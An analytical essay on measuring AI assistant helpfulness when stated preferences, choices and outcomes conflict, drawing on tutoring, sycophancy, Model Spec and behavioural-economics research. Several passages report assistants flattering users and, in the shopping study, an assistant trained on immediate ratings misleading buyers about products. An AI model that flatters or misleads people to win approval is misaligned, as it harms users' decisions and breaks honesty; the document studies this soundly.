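The refusals also reveal preferences, and people gave up money to act on them. By that standard, AI had passed before METR could measure how much time it saved. The programmers may have been right about the time AI saved. They may also have wanted something other than speed, since one said "my head's going to explode if I try to do too much" the old way. If AI makes work less tiring, an evaluator who measures only hours will miss a benefit programmers value.

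Somebody therefore has to choose which outcome to measure, and the choice can change the verdict. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR attributes the gap to people spending some of the time they save on less important work that AI has made easy, such as an interactive dashboard for a project that hardly needs one. METR has good reason to distrust these self-reported estimates, but the distinction between speed and value doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

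*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. After a teacher reviewed a maths topic, some students practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had either an ordinary chat version of GPT-4 or a tutor version that used hints prepared by teachers and avoided giving away the answer. All of them then sat an exam without AI.

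| Version of GPT-4 | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A developer who used the practice scores would conclude that both versions had helped. But the ordinary version lowered exam scores, and the tutor version made no clear difference to them. The students were poor judges of this, because those who used the ordinary version didn't think they had done worse in the exam.

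The exam is the better measure for a student who wants to understand mathematics. It is less obviously right for someone who will always have an assistant at work, or who needs to hand in one assignment and never plans to study the subject again. An evaluator could choose which outcome to measure based on each student's own goal. That is often sensible, but she would then be using the outcome to check whether the assistant served a stated preference, not as a separate standard.

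### What a good assistant would do

We don't judge an editor only by whether the writer liked the comments, or even by whether the book sold. We also ask whether he read it carefully and gave an honest opinion. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton propose judging AI systems in a similar way, by the norms of the role they fill. Their argument can be set out as follows:

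1. Preferences aren't basic. People form them from their values and their reasons, often at the moment of choosing.
2. Most of the preferences that developers collect apply to one context. A rater who calls a reply more helpful is judging how well it meets a criterion in that conversation, not how good it is for someone's life.
3. People's preferences are sometimes incomplete, because they can't rank two very different options, and they change over time. More information doesn't always settle which preference should count.
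4. A preference can be unacceptable, as when an angry person wants to hurt someone.
5. An assistant that helps a person for years, in many parts of her life, therefore needs a standard that tells it which preferences to serve and how. The preferences themselves can't supply it.
6. The role of an assistant can supply that standard, because people have ideas about what a good assistant does.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest four features of a good assistant. It doesn't assume it knows what a person prefers. When a choice is hard, such as between two careers, it helps her understand the options and stays neutral about which is best. It respects her values, which may take priority over an immediate request, and lets them develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might try to talk a furious user out of revenge. Such an assistant would also consider the sister who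 may never get an apology from the user of a flattering chatbot.

They add that developers already work partly this way. Raters in RLHF usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful. On this view, the raters' choices are evidence about a norm, and developers are wrong to describe RLHF as matching people's preferences.

The experiments on constructed preferences and present bias support the first three premises well, and few people would dispute the fourth. The last step is harder to defend. Someone could accept everything before it and conclude instead that an assistant should promote well-being, or do what is morally right, as in the last row of Gabriel's list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer the role because it is a narrower target, and because nobody knows how to turn an abstract moral ideal into instructions for a machine.

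The main objection is that "assistant" covers several roles. When the student asks for the answer to question four on Wednesday night, a good secretary would look it up, while a good tutor would offer a hint. The same program may work as both in one evening. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that matching preferences is adequate for narrow tasks where people know how to weigh one value against another, and give mathematics homework as an example. Bastani's experiment suggests that even homework isn't so simple, since a student may want correct answers, an understanding of the method, or both.

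One reply is that users can choose the role. The student can say she wants a tutor, and the norms of tutoring then cover what she didn't think to specify. This works well, but it gives much of the authority back to stated preferences. For norms that apply to every user, such as honesty, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate and agree on them. Until that happens, developers write the norms.

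### What developers say they aim at

Developers' published aims combine several of these standards. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published a few months after the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, which is an outcome. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and expects those whom ChatGPT helps to subscribe. Those are revealed preferences, which don't show whether a user came back because the last answer worked or because she is lonely.

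OpenAI also describes a norm that overrides both kinds of preference. If a user asks whether she should break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should help her think the decision through rather than give her an answer. She asked for an answer, and the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that she would probably have liked one. OpenAI's overall test is whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support, so the judge is someone who cares about the user rather than the user herself.

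OpenAI has since gone further on emotional attachment. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that clinicians helped define what counts as unhealthy attachment. A user's fondness for ChatGPT can't settle whether their attachment is unhealthy if the definition comes from clinicians.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. It gives the most explicit role to informed preference. Acceptable reliance on Claude, in this account, is the kind that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply provide it. The situation changes if she has said that she wants to improve her own skills, because that stated preference is evidence of what she would endorse.

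Other parts of the constitution are norms for a role. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as saying it loves a gift it dislikes, although many people would be glad to hear them. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they add value to our lives and not out of compulsion.

OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026. An earlier version, *Model Spec* (2025), aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the rules around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains agency as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Autonomy and agency usually go together, but a student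 who asks for an answer and gets it has exercised her autonomy without becoming any more able to solve the next problem.

The new version also addresses informed preference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its criticism of models that seek "immediate approval" and of models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. If a user wants to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that she might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. OpenAI therefore uses informed preference to choose what the model tells the user, and what she says after hearing it settles the final choice.

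These documents describe aims, not results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledges its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

### Who may overrule the user?

Informed preference, outcomes and role norms all allow someone else to decide that a user has chosen badly. Critics call this paternalism. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill discusses a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if there is only a risk that he will fall, the bystander should warn him and let him decide, since nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk.

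Most requests to assistants are more like the risky bridge. An evaluator may know how often agents reject novels with a slow middle, but not how much another rejection would matter to this novelist, or how glad she would be to have tried. Even if the evaluator predicted her informed preference correctly, she could still object that the decision was hers, because people want to run their own lives as well as have them go well.

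Developers also have more power than a bystander, because they can impose narrow ideas about how to live on hundreds of millions of people, while a friend can impose them on only a few. Users may never find out, because an assistant that steers them away from a choice doesn't show them the reply it would otherwise have given. The developer may also profit from the result, since a company that decides what is good for its customers could easily conclude that they should use its product more.

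Defenders answer that an assistant can't avoid influencing people. If the student gives no instruction, the assistant has to respond with either an answer or a hint, just as an employer has to enrol new staff in the savings plan or leave them out. This justifies choosing a default with some care for the user's interests, but not stopping her from changing it.

A better defence is that we can judge an assistant without overruling its users. When METR found that programmers had misjudged their speed, it published the result and left them to decide whether to keep using the tools. A school could likewise tell students what happened in Bastani's exam and let them choose between the two versions. The charge of paternalism is much stronger against an assistant that secretly acts on its guess about what a user would want than against a researcher who measures an outcome and reports it, provided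 she doesn't pretend that it is the only outcome worth having.

Mill exempted children and people who can't think clearly, and some of an assistant's users belong to those groups. Warning a delusional user and then doing as he asks would be a poor way of respecting him. But an assistant often can't tell from the text who is unwell and who is only unconventional, so a developer who relies on this exception will sometimes patronise people who can think clearly.

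### Which of the alternatives can anyone test?

Outcomes are the easiest to test. Researchers can randomly assign people to different assistants and compare their exam marks or hours worked, although METR's second trial shows that this quickly becomes difficult once people refuse to go without AI. Trials also can't show whether exam marks or hours worked are the right things to measure.

Nobody can observe a fully informed user, so an evaluator can defend almost any verdict by saying that users would agree if they knew more. The modest version, which corrects one belief at a time, can be tested. Suppose a researcher tells half of a group of students that people who practised with the ordinary version of GPT-4 did worse in the exam, then asks everyone to choose a version for the next month. If both halves make the same choices, either the students who were told didn't believe the result or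 ignorance of it was not why students chose the ordinary version.

To judge an assistant by role norms, an evaluator can write down what a good assistant would do and check whether the replies comply. OpenAI's rule about break-ups is specific enough for two graders to agree in most cases. Their grades would show whether ChatGPT follows the rule, but not whether the rule is good. The examples also have to be hard enough. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the examples OpenAI added to the new Model Spec, several considerations all point to the same answer. A model could get all of these right without its developer learning what it does when a user's request conflicts with her interests.

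## How can a test score an assistant when words and choices disagree?

Economists who study saving have long faced this problem, because people often handle their money differently from how they say they should. Beshears and colleagues name five conditions that make a choice a poor guide to a person's interests. All five can arise when people use an assistant.

People often accept whatever they are given, which is called passive choice. Far more employees save when they are enrolled in a savings plan unless they opt out than when they have to sign up. An assistant's tone and memory settings usually come preset too.

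Complexity leads people to put off a choice or misjudge the options. Limited experience makes this worse, because people learn mainly from feedback. New credit-card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes someone a third less likely to pay it again the next month. A programmer gets similar feedback when code crashes, but the novelist may never find out which comments on her book were right.

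Marketing can persuade people to pay more for the same thing. Some S&P 500 index funds charge about ten times as much as others, and differences in service don't explain the gap. An assistant that flatters its users is also marketing itself, since people rate flattering replies as better. The last condition is a choice between now and later, such as the student's choice between tonight's answer and next month's exam.

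More of these conditions hold for some tasks than for others. Few apply to a programmer who picks an assistant each morning and runs its code by lunchtime, but all except passive choice apply to the novelist's thumbs-up.

### Six methods as tests

Beshears and colleagues also describe six ways to estimate what would benefit people when their choices may not reveal it. They consider none sufficient by itself, but each suggests a way to test an assistant.

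| Method | Test of an assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Structural estimation | Estimate how much features such as length sway people's votes, and remove that effect | Someone must decide which influences are mistakes |
| Active decisions | Make users choose a tone, with nothing preselected | Users may not know what the options mean |
| Choices after long experience | See which version people keep after months of use | Use may change what they want |
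| Aggregated choices | Average the choices of many users | Errors remain if most people err in the same direction |
| Reported preferences | Ask users what they want and how sure they are | Answers cost nothing, and praise may make people surer |
| Informed preferences | Ask users again once they know the result | The result may depend on luck |

The voting website Arena uses a simple form of structural estimation. In 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, began to control for an answer's length and its use of headers, bold text and lists. The method adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

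P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + b(s_A − s_B))))

Here s measures a feature such as length, and b is its estimated effect on votes. The site then ranks models by r alone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the features, and found that a positive tone helped a model win votes, while a neutral tone made it less likely to win them.

Arena acknowledges that longer answers may also be better, for example because they show their reasoning. In that case, removing the effect of length also removes some of the effect of quality. The votes also can't show whether a taste for cheerful answers is a bias or part of what users want. In the economists' version of the method, the researcher has to state that judgment as a separate assumption.

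Self-reports can help identify which choices to trust less. People who chose low-fee index funds were more confident in their choice than people who chose expensive ones, so a tester could ask users how sure they are. But this check can fail, because a novelist who has just read that her book is nearly ready may be very sure of a poor choice.

### Choosing a setting

To run an active decision, a developer could ask every new user to choose between frank and encouraging comments before the assistant gives any. Some people will ignore the question. At the company that required a yes or no about its savings plan, about 95% of new employees answered, some after several reminders, and the rest were not enrolled. A tester should count people who never answer separately from those who choose the option they would have got by not answering.

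Users seem to welcome being able to choose an assistant's style. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026), people rated this idea at 6.19 and automatic adaptation at 6.08, both well above the midpoint of the scale. The scores are close, so they give little reason to prefer one idea over the other.

The options also have to be clear. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) let people adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders. Some asked for ready-made personalities to start from, and some wanted a label such as "Blunt Expert" to show what their settings would produce together. If a user can't predict what a slider will do, where she sets it is weak evidence of what she wants.

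One setting may not suit every request. Most of the research behind *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well assistants remember users' preferences, found that the best setting varied with people's circumstances, what they already knew and what they were asking for. The benchmark therefore allows different settings for work and personal life. The novelist might want blunt comments on a chapter and gentle ones about a quarrel with her sister, so a test should ask her specifically about the chapter.

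### Choosing after long use

According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, around 70% of votes on the site are the first in a session. Some of those voters may be regulars, but they are judging replies they have only just read. A choice made after months of using an assistant would draw on more experience.

Using an assistant can change what people want. This makes it harder to infer from a change in their choices that they have learned to avoid a mistake, as we naturally would when an experienced card holder stops paying late fees. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Before and after, they said whether they would take personal problems to an AI or to a human. The paper concludes that the experience shifted preferences even among people who had not chosen AI support.

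The alternatives can also become less appealing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none, and followed them for three weeks. If flattery has the effect in the title, someone could come to prefer a flattering assistant partly because it has made talking to her friends less rewarding. After a year she would know the assistant well, but her choosing it then would not show that she had been right to start using it.

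A comparison group helps with part of this problem. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. Some versions adapted to the user and one didn't. People's views of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly because of repeated exposure, not personalisation. A developer who tested only a personalised version might have credited personalisation with changes that would have happened anyway.

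### Rating the advice after seeing the result

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested delayed ratings in *RLHS*. They argue that a rating given at the end of a conversation depends partly on the user's guess about how well the advice will turn out. Much of the information behind that guess comes from the assistant. Training on such ratings can therefore reward an assistant for making users optimistic.

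In one study, researchers trained two versions of a shopping assistant, using an AI model in place of human raters. One learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulated purchase had shown whether the product met the shopper's needs.

Then 200 people tried one version or the other. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the assistant. They decided whether to buy and rated the assistant. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

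| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The score is −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the highest possible score is 1. The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who relied on them alone would have seen no reason to avoid the version that misled people.

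This case suited delayed ratings because the researchers set a requirement that the product either met or didn't. An editor's verdict on a novel, by contrast, is an opinion that another editor might not share. The method could also miss an assistant that talks people out of a good purchase, because people who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating.

Delayed ratings are practical for personal advice too. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed up with 2,302 participants two to three weeks after a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, and about 95% responded. Three-quarters of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, but their well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted about hobbies. Whether people followed the advice is therefore a poor substitute for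 asking how it turned out.

Telling people a fact doesn't guarantee they will take it in. Beshears and colleagues describe a two-page survey that explained employers' matching contributions to workers who weren't in a savings plan. It didn't lead them to join, although they were turning down free money. If users keep the same assistant after reading a short warning about flattery, a tester can't conclude that they had understood the risk all along.

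### Helping users to form a preference

The tests so far mostly assume that users already have a preference to measure. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) test whether an assistant helps users form one. Someone buying her first hiking boots can give her size, but she can't say how deep the tread should be if she doesn't know that tread depth matters.

One study divides a product's features into those a shopper can answer a question about, those she can judge only from examples, and those she needs explained. Its 25 participants imagined buying a sweater, and all of them asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. Examples led to a stated preference 85% of the time and explanations 75% of the time.

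The CoShop benchmark uses simulated shoppers built from real records of clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target, the last item that a real customer bought or rated highly, but starts out aware of only a few of the preferences that point to it. The assistant has up to five turns of conversation before it recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences formed by that point, and the assistant succeeds if the pick is the target.

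Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start, but only 27.6% when it had to help her form them. On that harder task, none of the five models, which are no longer the latest, scored above 56% on any type of product. They asked questions and showed examples but almost never explained technical features. When the researchers gave shoppers full descriptions of the examples that GPT-4.1-mini showed, its score rose from 36% to 46%.

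CoShop gives no credit to an assistant that finds the right item but leaves the shopper unable to recognise it. However, its answer key is a past choice, which could have been a mistake. The simulated shopper's eventual preferences are also fixed in advance, so an assistant can fail to bring them out but can't talk her into the wrong ones. A real assistant might persuade a customer to care about certain features because its sponsor's boots have them.

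The same idea could help the novelist make a better choice between frank and encouraging comments. The assistant could show her both kinds on one page of her draft, explain how they differ, and then ask which she wants for the rest.

### A rule that never overrules a choice

A developer who runs several of these tests may get conflicting results. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, which appeared in a journal in 2009, propose a cautious rule for conflicting choices. Option x ranks above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any situation that counts. In symbols:

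x P* y if y ∉ C(X, d) for every situation (X, d) that counts and in which X contains both x and y

X is the set of options, C(X, d) is what the person would choose from it, and d is an *ancillary condition*. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect her choice but that the evaluator doesn't treat as part of what she is choosing, such as the order of the options, the default or the time at which she decides. One way to recognise an ancillary condition is to imagine someone else deciding for her. A red car is still red if another person picks it, so colour belongs to the option, but when she chose it is a fact about her choosing, so it is ancillary.

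The rule never produces a circular ranking. If x ranked above y, y above z and z above x, she could not choose any of them from a menu of all three, but she has to choose one. The rule also never ranks anything on a menu above an option she chose from it in a situation that counts.

The drawback of this caution is that one contrary choice is enough to remove a ranking. Suppose a shopper buys strawberry jam when the shop has one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when it has thirty. The rule then gives no ranking between strawberry jam and no jam. Adding more situations can create more such conflicts but can't remove any, so an evaluator who counts every way of asking will often get no ranking.

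### Scoring the novelist's two replies

Suppose 100 novelists, including ours, test the frank and praising versions of the assistant on their own drafts. All figures are invented. For simplicity, each novelist gives exactly one thumbs-up, and nobody rates the two replies equally.

| Measure | Favour frank | Favour praising | Our novelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction, before reading any reply | 81 | 19 | Frank |
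| Thumbs-up, after reading the replies a day apart | 28 | 72 | Praising |
| Side-by-side choice | 36 | 64 | Praising |
| Setting kept after a month with both available | 45 | 55 | Praising |
| Higher rating after an editor's verdict | 74 | 26 | Frank |

The praising version does better on three measures and the frank version on two. Bernheim and Rangel's rule applies to one person at a time and uses only choices, so we have to treat the instruction and the late rating as choices too. Our novelist favoured each version at least once, so the rule doesn't rank the two versions for her. If, on all five measures, 12 of the 100 favoured the frank version and 9 favoured the praising version, the rule would give no ranking for the other 79.

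Bernheim and Rangel object to going with the majority of measures, because there is no natural way to count situations and a rare one may be the best for making a good decision. Our novelist favours praise by three measures to two, but if we count the thumbs-up and the side-by-side choice as one measure, the measures are tied at two each.

They prefer to exclude situations in which people misunderstand their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left and step in front of traffic coming from the right, but we don't conclude that they wanted to be hit. The novelist may have made a similar mistake if she chose the praise because she believed that her book was nearly ready. The frank version ranks first if we exclude everything she decided before the editor pointed out the book's faults, but the result changes if we exclude other decisions.

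| What counts | Measures left | Ranking for our novelist |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | All five | None |
| Judgments made after the editor's verdict | Late rating | Frank first |
| Judgments made after at least a month's use | Setting, late rating | None |
| Judgments made soon after reading the replies | Thumbs-up, side-by-side choice | Praising first |

An evaluator who excludes the novelist's earlier choices because she was uninformed has to say what she needed to know. If the replies were meant to help her get published, she needed to know whether an editor would object to the slow middle and the missing brother. If they were meant to keep her writing until she finished, she may have known enough in the first week, and her later rating may mostly reflect disappointment. Which version scores higher therefore depends on a value judgment about what the replies were for.

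Bernheim and Rangel would also exclude fewer choices than the second row of the table does. Their test is whether someone misunderstood information available to her. The brother's disappearance was in her own manuscript, so a choice she made without noticing it might be excluded. The editor's verdict didn't exist yet, so she couldn't have misunderstood it.

Beshears and colleagues think governments should advise people only when the measures tend to agree, and should leave them free to ignore the advice. A developer could likewise preselect a tone for the 21 novelists whose measures all agree, let them change it, and ask the other 79 what they want.

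### What to disclose

In this invented test, one developer could truthfully report that novelists preferred the praising version by 64 to 36, and another that they preferred the frank version by 74 to 26. Real advice can raise the same problem. Stanford GSB describes research in which AI answers to people's money questions consistently favoured safer options such as high-yield savings accounts, although only 20% of people had asked about saving. About 40% of those who wrote prompts had less than $10,000 in savings, while most simulated users over 30 built up meaningful savings. The advice might score poorly against people's requests or past behaviour but well with a financial planner.

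A report of such a test should therefore state:

- which reference standard the tester used, who chose it and what they took the assistant's help to be for
- the result on every measure, including those that disagree, before any average
- what people knew when they gave each answer, and how long they had used the assistant
- what happened if they did nothing, and how many left the default in place
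- which answers the tester excluded and why, with the results both with and without them
- whether the answers came from real or simulated users, whether those users bore any consequences, and whether they answered the same way when asked again
- how many people dropped out before the final measure

Dropouts could skew the result for the novelists. Some who read the frank reply might give up and never send their book to an editor. The late ratings would then leave out the people the frank reply had served worst, making it look better than it was.
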